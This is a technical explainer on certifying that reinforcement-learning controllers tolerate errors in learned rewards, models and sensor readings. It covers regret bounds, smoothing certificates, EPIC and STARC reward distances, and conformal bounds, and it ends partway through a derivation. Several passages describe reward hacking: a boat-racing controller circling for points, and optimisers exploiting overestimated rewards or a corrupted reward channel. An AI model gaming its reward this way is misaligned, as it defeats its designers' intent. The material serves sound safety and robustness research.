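# Certifying that a learned controller tolerates small errors in its learned reward or model

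## What a certificate for a learned controller says

A controller is a rule that maps the current state of a system to an action. Thermostats and the software that steers warehouse robots both follow such rules. Engineers used to write these rules by hand. To learn a controller, a computer uses data to estimate a reward (a number for how good each step is), a model (a description of how actions change the state), or both, and then searches for the rule that does best on those estimates. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this search, and its researchers call the rule a policy.

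A learned reward or model is always somewhat wrong. A certificate is a proof that a stated property of the controller holds for every error within a stated set, including errors that nobody thought to test. But its usefulness depends on which set and property the designer chose.

### Rewards, values and regret

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state $s$, the controller takes an action $a$, a reward $r(s,a)$ arrives, and the system moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. A controller $\pi$ assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to each state. Later rewards count for less: each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1. The value of a state under $\pi$ is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on:

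$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_t\sim\pi(s_t)\Big]$$

The Q-value of an action is the value of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. It obeys the Bellman equation, which splits the future into one step and the rest:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}\big[\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\big]$$

An optimal controller takes the action with the highest Q-value in every state. Regret is the value lost by using another controller $\pi$, $V^{*}(s)-V^{\pi}(s)$, where $V^{*}$ is the optimal value. Both values depend on the true reward and dynamics, which the designer doesn't have, so the designer needs to bound the regret instead of computing it.

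A robot at a junction chooses route A, B or C once and stays on it permanently. The true rewards per step are 0.80, 0.78 and 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. A constant reward $r$ at every step has a total discounted value of $r/(1-\gamma)$, here $10r$, so the three routes have values 8, 7.8 and 0. (The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter.) Suppose the robot learned its rewards from data and estimated 0.78 for A and 0.79 for B. It takes B, and its regret, the value it loses by not taking the best route, is 0.2, or 2.5 per cent of the best value. If its estimates had ranked C highest, the regret would be 8, or 100 per cent of the best value.

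Control engineers usually work with a cost, a reward with its sign reversed, and with states that are numbers. The smallest useful case has a state $x$, an action $u$, a next state $x+u$ and a cost of $x^2+u^2$ per step: bring $x$ to zero, but without pushing hard. This is a linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, the standard problem with linear dynamics and quadratic cost. Its optimal controller is a constant gain, $u=Kx$, and its optimal total cost is $Px^2$ for some number $P$. De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give the general formulas, which for this system reduce to

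$$P=1+\frac{\gamma P}{1+\gamma P},\qquad K=-\frac{\gamma P}{1+\gamma P}$$

Without discounting ($\gamma=1$), this gives $P\approx1.618$ and $K\approx-0.618$. Each step then shrinks the state to about 38 per cent of its previous value, so a state that starts at 10 falls to 3.8, 1.5 and 0.6 as it approaches zero.

### Where the error gets in

The error can be in the learned reward, as when the robot assigns route B a reward of 0.79 instead of 0.78, or in the learned model, as when a push of $u$ actually moves the state by $1.2u$.

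Error can also enter through the computation that turns reward and model into a controller, even when both are perfect. In the linear system with $\gamma=1$, for example, the equation for $P$ becomes $P^2=1+P$, which has a second root, $-0.618$. That root gives the controller $u=1.618x$, which makes the state grow by a factor of 2.6 at every step. A person would reject the negative root because a sum of squares cannot be negative, but fitting a neural network to satisfy the equation does not by itself rule it out. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) proves that, for discounted linear-quadratic problems in continuous time, at most one solution of the corresponding equation gives a stable system.

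The remaining entry point is the sensor. Reward, model and computation may all be right, and the robot may still misread where it is.

Disturbances can also be sorted by the stage at which they occur. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark with over sixty tasks, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) distinguish disturbances to the observed state, the observed reward, the action before it is executed, and the environment itself, meaning its dynamics and reward function. They attribute part of the fragility of existing robust controllers to designing each one for a single type of disturbance.

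*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) derives one bound on the reward lost to wrong transition probabilities and another on the reward lost to wrong observations. Both bounds grow with the spread of the controller's values across states, and the paper concludes that the two disturbances have similar effects on total reward. But the bounds require different inputs, and knowing one input does not determine the other. The transition bound requires the distance between the true and assumed transition probabilities, while the observation bound requires the amount by which a misreading shifts the controller's action probabilities.

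### The three parts of a certificate

Every certificate specifies a set of errors allowed, a property guaranteed, and the sense in which the guarantee holds.

For the robot, the set of errors might allow every reward to differ from its learned value by up to 0.01. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) applies two budgets at every state and action, one for the distance between the true and nominal transition probabilities and one for the distance between the true and nominal reward distributions. Determining whether the true rewards and transition probabilities lie inside the set requires separate data and assumptions.

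The shape of the error set matters as well as its size. Two rewards can differ greatly in value and still make the same behaviour optimal. Potential-based shaping, for example, adds a bonus for reaching a state and deducts it on leaving, so the bonuses cancel along any path. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups rewards that differ only by shaping and defines its error set over the groups, so that harmless differences do not count toward the allowed error. The paper reports that this makes robust training more effective.

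The strongest guarantee is that a property always holds. The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes methods that push a whole set of inputs through a neural network and bound every possible output. The answer to a question such as "does the decision stay the same for every input in this box?" is yes, no or unsure. It can be "unsure" because exact answers take too long to compute for networks of reasonable size, and the faster methods replace the network's curves with looser, simpler bounds.

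In the weaker sense, a certificate holds "with a stated probability". That probability may be how often the controller succeeds, such as a robot reaching its goal in at least 90 per cent of runs. It may also be how reliable the estimate of that success rate is, such as when a procedure based on samples gives a valid lower limit 95 per cent of the time. Many certificates contain both probabilities, but reports of them sometimes quote only one.

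The same three parts can be used in reverse, by fixing the property and finding the largest error that preserves it, called the robustness radius. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) does this for controllers that see the state only through imperfect observations. It computes how far the true observation probabilities may stray from the assumed ones before the controller's value can drop below a chosen threshold. The worst-case value never rises as the permitted deviation grows, so a standard root-finding routine can find the limit.

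### Certificates against wrong sensor readings

Much of the work called "certified robust reinforcement learning" concerns only sensor readings. An adversary adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the controller's observation of the state $s$, so the controller acts on $s+\delta$. The adversary does not change the true state, the dynamics or the reward function.

The common technique is randomised smoothing. The designer deliberately adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the readings and averages over it, and the average cannot change much when a small further disturbance arrives. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, apply this to Q-values. If $\tilde Q(a_1)$ and $\tilde Q(a_2)$ are the highest and second-highest smoothed Q-values in a state, and all values lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, then the chosen action stays the same for every disturbance no larger than

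$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(a_1)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(a_2)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. Suppose the robot's smoothed Q-values for A and B are 8 and 7.8 and the range is 0 to 10. The radius is then about $0.035\,\sigma$, which is small because the two routes are nearly tied. In practice the smoothed values come from sampled noise, so the radius holds with a stated confidence. Wu and colleagues also certify the total reward of a whole run. For deterministic environments they search through every sequence of actions that disturbances of a given size could provoke, and take the worst outcome.

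*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) certifies the total reward directly and lets individual actions change. The adversary has a budget $B$ for the entire run, may use it at the worst moments, and may adapt to what has happened so far. If the noisy controller reaches a given total reward with probability $p$ when there is no attack, it reaches that total under attack with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma)$. For $p=0.95$ and $B=\sigma$, this guaranteed probability is 74 per cent. The experiments estimated performance from 10,000 episodes at 95 per cent confidence. On the video game Pong and the pole-balancing task Cartpole, the certified lower bound on total reward was higher than what undefended controllers achieved under an actual attack. The Pong result is for a single round, and Kumar, Levine and Feizi found that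 the guarantee does not scale to a full game.

Later work extends these bounds. The certified return falls quickly towards zero as the permitted disturbance grows. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training the controller for a large radius from the start, which gave up to twice the certified return of its baselines. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) covers tampering with actions as well as further ways of measuring the disturbance. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) certifies an objective that penalises variable returns. It reports that some risk aversion during training raises the certified floor, but too much lowers it again.

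All of these methods hold the reward function fixed. Suppose the robot's learned rewards are badly wrong: 0 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.80 for C. The two highest Q-values are again 8 and 7.8, and the CROP formula again returns $0.035\,\sigma$, this time for route C. This calculation does not use the true reward. The certificate is valid, since small misreadings will not move the robot off route C, but the robot loses all 8 units of value by taking that route.

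Policy smoothing has the same gap when the reward is learned, because the certified lower bound then applies to the learned reward. The gap does not arise in an Atari game, where the score is the objective. Kumar and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier method by Lütjens and colleagues, whose guarantee applies to the Q-value that the network approximates rather than to the reward the controller actually receives.

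### Value, actions and stability come apart

A certificate can guarantee that the loss of value stays below some number, that the controller's actions do not change, that the state returns to its target and stays there (stability), or that the state never enters a forbidden region (safety). In general, one of these guarantees cannot substitute for another.

The robot that takes B instead of A has changed its action but lost only 0.2. Similarly, the paddle's movements in Pong hardly matter while the ball is still far away. Conversely, a robot hard-wired to take C never changes its action under any error, yet its regret is 8. A controller whose actions match those of the truly optimal controller has no regret, but CROP compares a controller's actions with its own actions on clean readings, and a bad controller can pass that comparison.

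A small loss of value does not guarantee stability either. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves that a finite discounted cost is equivalent to "discounted stability", under a condition which ensures that growth in the state increases the cost. Discounted stability only requires the state to grow more slowly than the discount shrinks the cost. With $\gamma=0.9$, the linear system under $u=0.01x$ has a discounted cost of about $12x^2$, even though the state grows by 1 per cent a step without limit.

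Even a controller with zero regret can make a stable system unstable. De Brusse and colleagues describe a two-dimensional system that settles if left alone, but that the exactly optimal controller destabilizes for discount factors $\gamma$ between 0.02 and 0.12. Discount factors that low are rare in practice, and stability is guaranteed once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, so the example mainly shows that such a failure is possible. It also shows that a controller can fail a certificate and still be stable. Stability holds for every discount factor above 0.12, but one published test based on the optimal value function confirms it only from 0.97 upwards, and De Brusse and colleagues' improved test only from 0.30.

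Stability is an equally weak guide to the other two. The controller $u=-0.01x$ brings the linear system to zero, but at an undiscounted cost of about $50x^2$ when $1.6x^2$ was possible. Any gain between $-2$ and 0 stabilises the system, so an error that moves the gain from $-0.618$ to $-0.9$ leaves it stable but changes the action in every state except zero. Conversely, no error can change the actions of a controller that always outputs $u=0$, but that controller leaves the state where it started.

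A controller can also be stable without being safe. Under $u=-1.9x$ the state swings from 10 to $-9$ to 8.1 and eventually settles at zero, but if there is a wall at $-5$, the first step crosses it.

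## Measuring the error in the learned reward or model

Before a certificate can allow for errors up to some size, somebody has to find that size. For a reward, the obvious method is to subtract the learned numbers from the true ones and take the largest gap. This can mislead in both directions. The true rewards for routes A, B and C are still 0.80, 0.78 and 0, and two robots have learned different estimates:

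- Learned rewards of 5.80, 5.78 and 5.00 are wrong by 5 everywhere, and the robot takes A, the best route.
- Learned rewards of 0.78, 0.79 and 0 are wrong by at most 0.02, and the robot takes B.

### Differences that do not matter

Adding a constant $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every controller, so the ranking of controllers stays the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also preserves the ranking. Potential-based shaping is a larger family of harmless changes. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the state, called the potential, and let the reward depend on the next state $s'$ as well:

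$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The added terms cancel along a run except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, and no controller can influence the starting state $s_0$. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. With $\gamma=0.9$, setting $\Phi=-50$ everywhere adds 5 to every reward and 50 to the value of every route.

This cancellation requires a run that never ends. If a run stops at step $T$, a term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ is left over and can change the ranking. For example, a constant bonus of 5 per step would reward a delivery robot for delaying its arrival, so a designer should check how runs end before ignoring a constant.

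*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that shaping preserves the optimal controllers in every environment, and that no other kind of addition to the reward does so without further assumptions about the environment. If the transition probabilities are known, moving reward between possible next states also preserves the optimal controllers, as long as the expected reward stays the same. For example, an action that gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability is worth the same as one that always gives 0.5.

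### EPIC and STARC distances

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, removes shaping and scale before it compares two rewards. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, replace each reward with a standard version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently from distributions that the designer picks. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers $R(s,a,s')$ and raises $-\mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')]$ by the same amount. Changes in the potential of $s'$ cancel in a similar way, so rewards that differ only by shaping have the same standard version. The EPIC distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard versions over a chosen "coverage distribution" of transitions. The distance is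 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

If the robot could choose its route again at every step, the problem would have a single state, and the standard version would be each reward minus the average of the three. The estimates 5.80, 5.78 and 5.00 would then be at distance 0 from the true rewards, and the estimates 0.78, 0.79 and 0 would be at distance 0.016.

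Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of a controller that is optimal for the learned reward is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$$

where $\|R\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward. The number $K$ measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the controllers do: at no time may a transition be more than $K$ times as likely under either reward's optimal controller as it is in the coverage distribution. For the robot with equal coverage of all routes, $K=3$, and the bound comes to more than 5 when the actual regret is 0.2.

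In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) found two weaknesses in EPIC. EPIC can give a positive distance between rewards that rank all controllers identically in every environment. Its regret bound also scales with the size of the reward, which may be huge even when the best and worst controllers are almost equally good, so the bound can exceed the largest possible regret.

Their own family of distances standardises differently. One version fixes any controller $\pi$, computes its value $V^\pi$ under the reward being standardised, and sets

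$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'\sim P(\cdot|s,a)}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

This removes shaping and also averages over the next state. Dividing the result by its own length removes scale, and an ordinary distance between the two results completes the calculation. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected value of a controller under the true reward. For any STARC distance $d$ there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever the learned reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$,

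$$J(\pi_1)-J(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)\big)\,d$$

Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, which shows that some such pair of controllers loses at least a fixed multiple of $d$. A small distance is therefore sufficient and necessary for a low worst-case regret, at least with finitely many states and actions. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for the STARC distance that used the same norms.

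STARC distances depend on the transition probabilities, which EPIC ignores. They can be estimated from sampled transitions, but sampling noise inflates the estimate. In Reacher, a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, although the true distance is 0. The estimate for a random reward was 1.38. Such estimates can rank candidate rewards but are too loose to serve as an error bound.

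Both distances also require a true reward for comparison, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest collecting enough expensive data once to build a reference reward within some distance $\epsilon$ of the true one. By the triangle inequality, any learned reward's distance from the true reward is then at most its distance from the reference plus $\epsilon$. But someone still has to justify $\epsilon$, and hand-written references can be poor. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers watched simulated humanoid robots that were supposed to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 learned controllers scored above 75 per cent on the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two raters is a small sample, but controllers that the researchers scripted to hop backwards or rock in place earned comparable scores.

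### What each measure can support

The table compares three learned rewards for the robot, assuming that 1 per cent of the training data came from route C and the rest equally from A and B. The angle is between the true and learned rewards after subtracting each one's average.

| Learned rewards for A, B, C | Largest error | Average error over training data | Angle | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
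| 5.80, 5.78, 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.78, 0.79, 0 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 1.9° | 0.2 |
| 0.80, 0.78, 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 174° | 8 |

A bound on the largest error supports guarantees for every controller, because the reward is wrong by at most that much wherever the controller goes. The designer may first choose the constant and the potential that minimize the largest error, which would reduce the 5.00 in the table to 0.

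Learning theory usually bounds average error. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), for example, bounds the mean squared error of a learned reward over a distribution of inputs and actions. Such a bound supports guarantees only for controllers that visit states in roughly the same proportions as the data, because the error may be concentrated where data were rare, as it is on route C in the last row.

Weighting the error by a controller's occupancy avoids that problem. Occupancy is the discounted share of time the controller spends on each state-action pair. The weighted average error times the effective horizon bounds the error in that controller's predicted value. But the weights are unknown until the controller exists, and they change whenever it is retrained.

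*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) measures the angle between the learned and true rewards after projecting both onto the directions in which controllers' occupancies can differ. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all controllers identically, and the paper uses it to decide when to stop optimising. The angle has no units, so converting it into a loss in value requires a separate figure for how much value is at stake.

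For a learned model with random transitions, the usual measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each next state. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) requires uniform bounds on both this distance and the reward error, and uses them to bound the error in the predicted total reward of every controller. In the linear system, predicting $x+u$ when the truth is $x+1.2u$ gives an error of $0.2|u|$, which has no upper limit if pushes can be arbitrarily large. Control engineers therefore bound the error in the coefficients (here 0.2).

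### Getting a bound from data

Most bounds on this error start from noisy measurements of the true values. These are easy to collect for a model, because the actual next state can be observed one step after the prediction, but a person or a program has to supply the true value of a reward.

In a small problem, it is enough to count. Suppose a route's reward readings are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and are correct on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, after $n$ readings their mean is within

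$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true reward with probability at least $1-\delta$. Results of this kind are called concentration inequalities. To cover three routes at once, the designer divides $\delta$ by three. Separating A from B requires an error below 0.01 on each, which at 95 per cent confidence takes about 24,000 readings per route. Estimated transition probabilities improve at the same rate, $1/\sqrt n$, but need more data when there are more possible next states. Counting also requires many visits to every state and action, which is impossible when states are continuous.

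A linear structure lets observations of one state inform the estimate for another. Suppose the reward is $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of features and $\theta$ an unknown list of weights. Regularised least squares gives an estimate $\hat\theta$. With $V=\lambda I+\sum\phi\phi^\top$ summed over the data, the true weights lie, with probability at least $1-\delta$, in the ellipsoid

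$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top V(\theta-\hat\theta)\le\beta^2$$

where $\beta$ depends on the noise level, $\delta$ and an assumed limit on the size of $\theta$, and grows only slowly with the amount of data. The reward error at any state and action is then at most $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top V^{-1}\phi}$. This is small in directions that the data cover well and large elsewhere.

Linear dynamics work the same way, and the data can fail to cover a direction. Let the next state be $ax+bu$ plus noise, where $a=b=1$ but the designer does not know these values. If the controller always pushes with $u=-0.618x$, the data determine only $a-0.618b$, so the pair $a=1.618$, $b=2$ fits just as well as the true values, however long the experiment runs. Adding random pushes lets the data distinguish the two pairs. If $a$ is known, the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, and the squared pushes sum to 100,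 a 95 per cent interval for $b$ extends about 0.02 on either side of the estimate. The ellipsoid is valid only if the relation is linear in the chosen features, and more data will not correct the error from a missing feature.

Lipschitz extrapolation assumes a limit on steepness instead of linearity. If the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the learned reward by at most $\hat L$, then an error of $\epsilon_i$ at a sampled point can grow to at most $\epsilon_i+(L+\hat L)d$ at distance $d$ from it. The designer can often compute $\hat L$ from the learned function, but $L$ has to come from knowledge of the task. The steepest slope seen in the data is only a lower bound on $L$, because the true reward may change more sharply between samples. The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with dimension. A grid with ten points along each axis has 100 points in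 two dimensions and ten billion in ten.

Conformal prediction bounds the learned reward's error without assuming linearity or a known steepness. The designer sets aside some examples with known true rewards, computes the learned reward's error on each, and sorts the errors. With 99 examples, the error on the next example is no larger than the 90th smallest error with probability at least 90 per cent. This assumes only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new examples is equally likely. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) uses a one-sided version to get lower limits on the scores of models that grade the steps of a language model's reasoning.

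Optimisation undermines this assumption because a search for high predicted reward will find actions whose reward the model overestimates (see the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The states that a trained controller visits are therefore not exchangeable with the calibration examples. One partial remedy is in *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026), which bounds the probability of a large error in a learned value function on unseen states, even though an adaptive process chose the verification samples.

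The coverage is also an average over examples. A 90 per cent interval may miss the true value every time in one rare state, and over ten steps the guaranteed probability that all ten intervals hold can fall to zero. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026) warns that coverage does not automatically bound the loss from decisions that depend on it.

Often nobody can state the true reward, and people can only say which of several outcomes they prefer. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) extends conformal sets to this case. It bounds each candidate's reward relative to the average across the candidates, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the preferences. The guarantee holds only if the model of how rewards produce preferences is correct, which is a much stronger assumption than exchangeability.

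### Disagreement within an ensemble

A cheaper and very common practice is to train several models and look at their spread. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual formula for $M$ models $\hat f_m$ with mean prediction $\mu$:

$$u(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big\|\hat f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big\|^2$$

A large spread is evidence of error. If two reward models differ by 0.4 on the same action, at least one is wrong by 0.2 or more. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data and found that their scores for the same responses varied. But the spread gives only a lower bound on the error, so it can't supply the upper bound that a certificate needs.

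Agreement among models gives no upper limit on their error, because they may share a mistake. Five models that all put route C between 0.79 and 0.81 have a tiny spread and an error of about 0.8. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) splits each model's error into a shared part and an individual part, and proves that disagreement cannot reveal the shared part without outside evidence or further assumptions. Gleave and colleagues suggest that where no true reward exists, a large cluster of similar reward models is more likely to be correct because several methods produced it. The proof weakens this suggestion, since the inference is reasonable only to the extent that the methods would make different mistakes.

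In practice, ensemble members often share most of their network. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined a learned model of robot dynamics with five output layers on one common trunk. Replacing it with five separately trained models improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 2.0 on four test runs and 1.8 on twenty. The separate models also had 3.5 times as many parameters, so the paper does not attribute the whole gain to independence. It concludes that neither ensemble's spread is an error interval. Even when the models are independent, their spread does not reflect errors from a shared assumption, such as leaving out the same input.

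The ensemble's spread can still help set a proper bound. If the designer divides each held-out error by the spread before sorting, the conformal interval is wider where the models disagree more. The guarantee comes from the held-out true values, so it holds even if the spread predicts the error poorly.

### One-sided certificates

Someone who only wants to guarantee a minimum performance can ignore the possibility that the learned reward is too low. Ishikawa and Tamano (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, start from the assumption that the true reward $R^*$ satisfies

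$$R^*\ge R-U$$

where $R$ is the observed reward and $U$ is a margin that may vary with the situation and action. Their setting is medical: a rule assigns each patient one of two treatments, once. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, they define the certified reward as $R-U$, or 0 if that is negative. The true value of any rule is then at least its value under the certified reward. The same holds for a controller that acts repeatedly in a known environment, because lowering the reward at every step cannot raise the total.

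The margin changes which rule looks best only if it penalises some rules more than others. Suppose the robot's learned rewards for A and B are 0.80 and 0.78. A margin of 0.05 on both leaves A ahead. If the margin is 0.05 on A but only 0.01 on B, the certified rewards are 0.75 and 0.77, and the robot chooses B with a guaranteed value of 7.7. Its regret is not guaranteed to be small, because a one-sided certificate gives no upper bound on A's value.

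Values estimated from a finite sample need a further deduction, which Ishikawa and Tamano obtain from PAC-Bayes theory. The theory covers rules drawn at random from a distribution $Q$ and charges for the distance $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\Pi_0)$ between $Q$ and a distribution $\Pi_0$ fixed before seeing the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true value is at least the estimated certified value minus

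$$K_\varepsilon\left\{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\Pi_0)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta n}+\frac{\eta}{8}\right\}$$

where $n$ is the number of patients, $\eta$ is a learning rate fixed in advance, and $K_\varepsilon$ is 3 when the data come from a trial that assigned the two treatments with equal probability. With 2,000 patients, a KL distance of 5, $\eta=0.18$ and 95 per cent confidence, the deduction is 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

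None of this produces $U$. Ishikawa and Tamano either assume that $U$ is valid or calibrate it on separate data and multiply the two confidence levels, so that two guarantees of 95 per cent give about 90 per cent. In their study of alerts for acute kidney injury, $U$ comes from uncertainty about how much weight each outcome should get. The reward gives a weight of 0.60 to survival, 0.25 to avoiding dialysis and 0.15 to avoiding progression of the injury, and the weights may shift by up to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. A patient who survives without dialysis but whose injury progresses scores 0.85 under the central weights and 0.80 under the least favourable ones, so $U$ is 0.05. This covers disagreement about the weights but not outcomes that the reward omits. In simulations where the observed reward was too optimistic for some patients, their method kept regret low as the uncertainty grew, while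 the regret of standard methods rose. The simulations supplied the correct $U$, so they did not test how well anyone can estimate it.

### When the reward signal itself is wrong

Taking more readings narrows the interval around their average, but this helps only if the readings are right on average. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies the case where they are not. In its setting, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and an unknown corruption function turns it into the observed reward. In one example, a boat-racing game, the learned controller circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race.

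They prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every controller has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst controller. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where a true reward of $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes to keep the observations identical. For the robot, the observed rewards of 0.80, 0.78 and 0 may be correct, or the true rewards may be 0.20, 0.22 and 1. Taking A gives a regret of 0 in the first world and 8 in the mirror world, while taking C gives 8 in the first and 0 in the mirror world. Tossing a coin between A and C gives a regret of 4 in both worlds, and no strategy has a better worst case. More data from the same signal cannot help, since both worlds produce the same data.

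Some assumption about the corruption is therefore unavoidable. Most certificates assume that the observed reward is always within $\epsilon$ of the true one, but Everitt and colleagues reject this assumption because all their examples violate it. In the lagoon, the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero, so $\epsilon$ would have to be nearly as large as the whole reward range. They instead assume that some states are known to be safe from corruption and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. These assumptions are still not enough for a controller that learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state. They construct environments with at most two corrupt states in which such a controller has nearly the worst possible regret, even if it reasons correctly about possible corruption.

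*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* proposes a remedy called "decoupled" feedback, which lets the controller learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state. A robot in the kitchen might ask a person whether standing in the shower is as rewarding as its sensor indicates. The controller can learn the true reward of every state in finite expected time if, for each state, it can observe that reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, at most $q$ observations are wrong, so a majority vote gives the true reward.

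Everitt and colleagues judge four kinds of data by this condition. Ordinary reward signals meet it only when there is no corruption. Watching a human expert act is better, but reveals the rewards only of states a few steps away, so corruption can still mislead the controller. Stories about what people value can describe any state from almost anywhere, and careful human evaluations can take place in a safe state such as the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues expect the last two to work under reasonably realistic assumptions, and a combination of sources to be safest.

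The condition suits a faulty sensor, whose errors depend on where the robot is when it receives the information. It doesn't suit a supervisor who misjudges the shower in the same way wherever the robot asks, because every observation contains the same error and a majority vote repeats it.

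## Bounding the loss of performance

A few lines of algebra turn an error bound for the learned reward or model into a bound on lost value. The first step bounds the difference between a fixed controller's true value and the value that the learned reward and model predict for it. The second step applies this bound to both the truly optimal controller and the one the designer picked, which gives a bound on regret.

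### Reward error with a fixed controller

Let the dynamics be known, and let the learned reward $\hat R$ differ from the true reward $R$ by at most $\epsilon$ for every state and action. A fixed controller $\pi$ passes through the same states and takes the same actions whichever reward the designer uses to score it. At step $t$ the two scores differ by at most $\epsilon$, and discounting shrinks this to $\gamma^t\epsilon$. Adding up all the steps gives

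$$|V^{\pi}(s)-\hat V^{\pi}(s)|\le\epsilon+\gamma\epsilon+\gamma^2\epsilon+\dots=\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\hat V^{\pi}$ is the predicted value. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward error of 0.05 moves the predicted value of a route by at most 0.5.

No smaller bound holds in general, because a learned reward that is too high by $\epsilon$ everywhere produces exactly this error. Such a constant shift is harmless. The damaging errors make the learned reward too low on the best route and too high on a worse one.

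### Adding model error

If the learned model is wrong too, the real run and the predicted run reach different states. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest reward error and $\epsilon_T$ the largest transition error, measured as the sum over next states of the absolute difference between the true and predicted probabilities (twice the total variation distance). Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so every value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$.

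The Bellman equation for $\pi$ splits the gap between true and predicted value into three parts:

$$V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}=\big[R-\hat R\big]+\gamma\big[\mathbb{E}_{P}V^{\pi}-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}V^{\pi}\big]+\gamma\big[\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}V^{\pi}-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\hat V^{\pi}\big]$$

- The first bracket is the reward error of the current step, at most $\epsilon_R$.
- The second averages the same values under the true and the predicted probabilities. The model puts at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability in the wrong place, and moving probability from one state to another changes the value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ per unit moved. This part is therefore at most $\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$.
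- The third is the same gap one step later, so it is at most $\gamma e$, where $e$ is the largest gap in any state.

Together these give $e\le\epsilon_R+\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))+\gamma e$, and solving for $e$ gives the simulation lemma:

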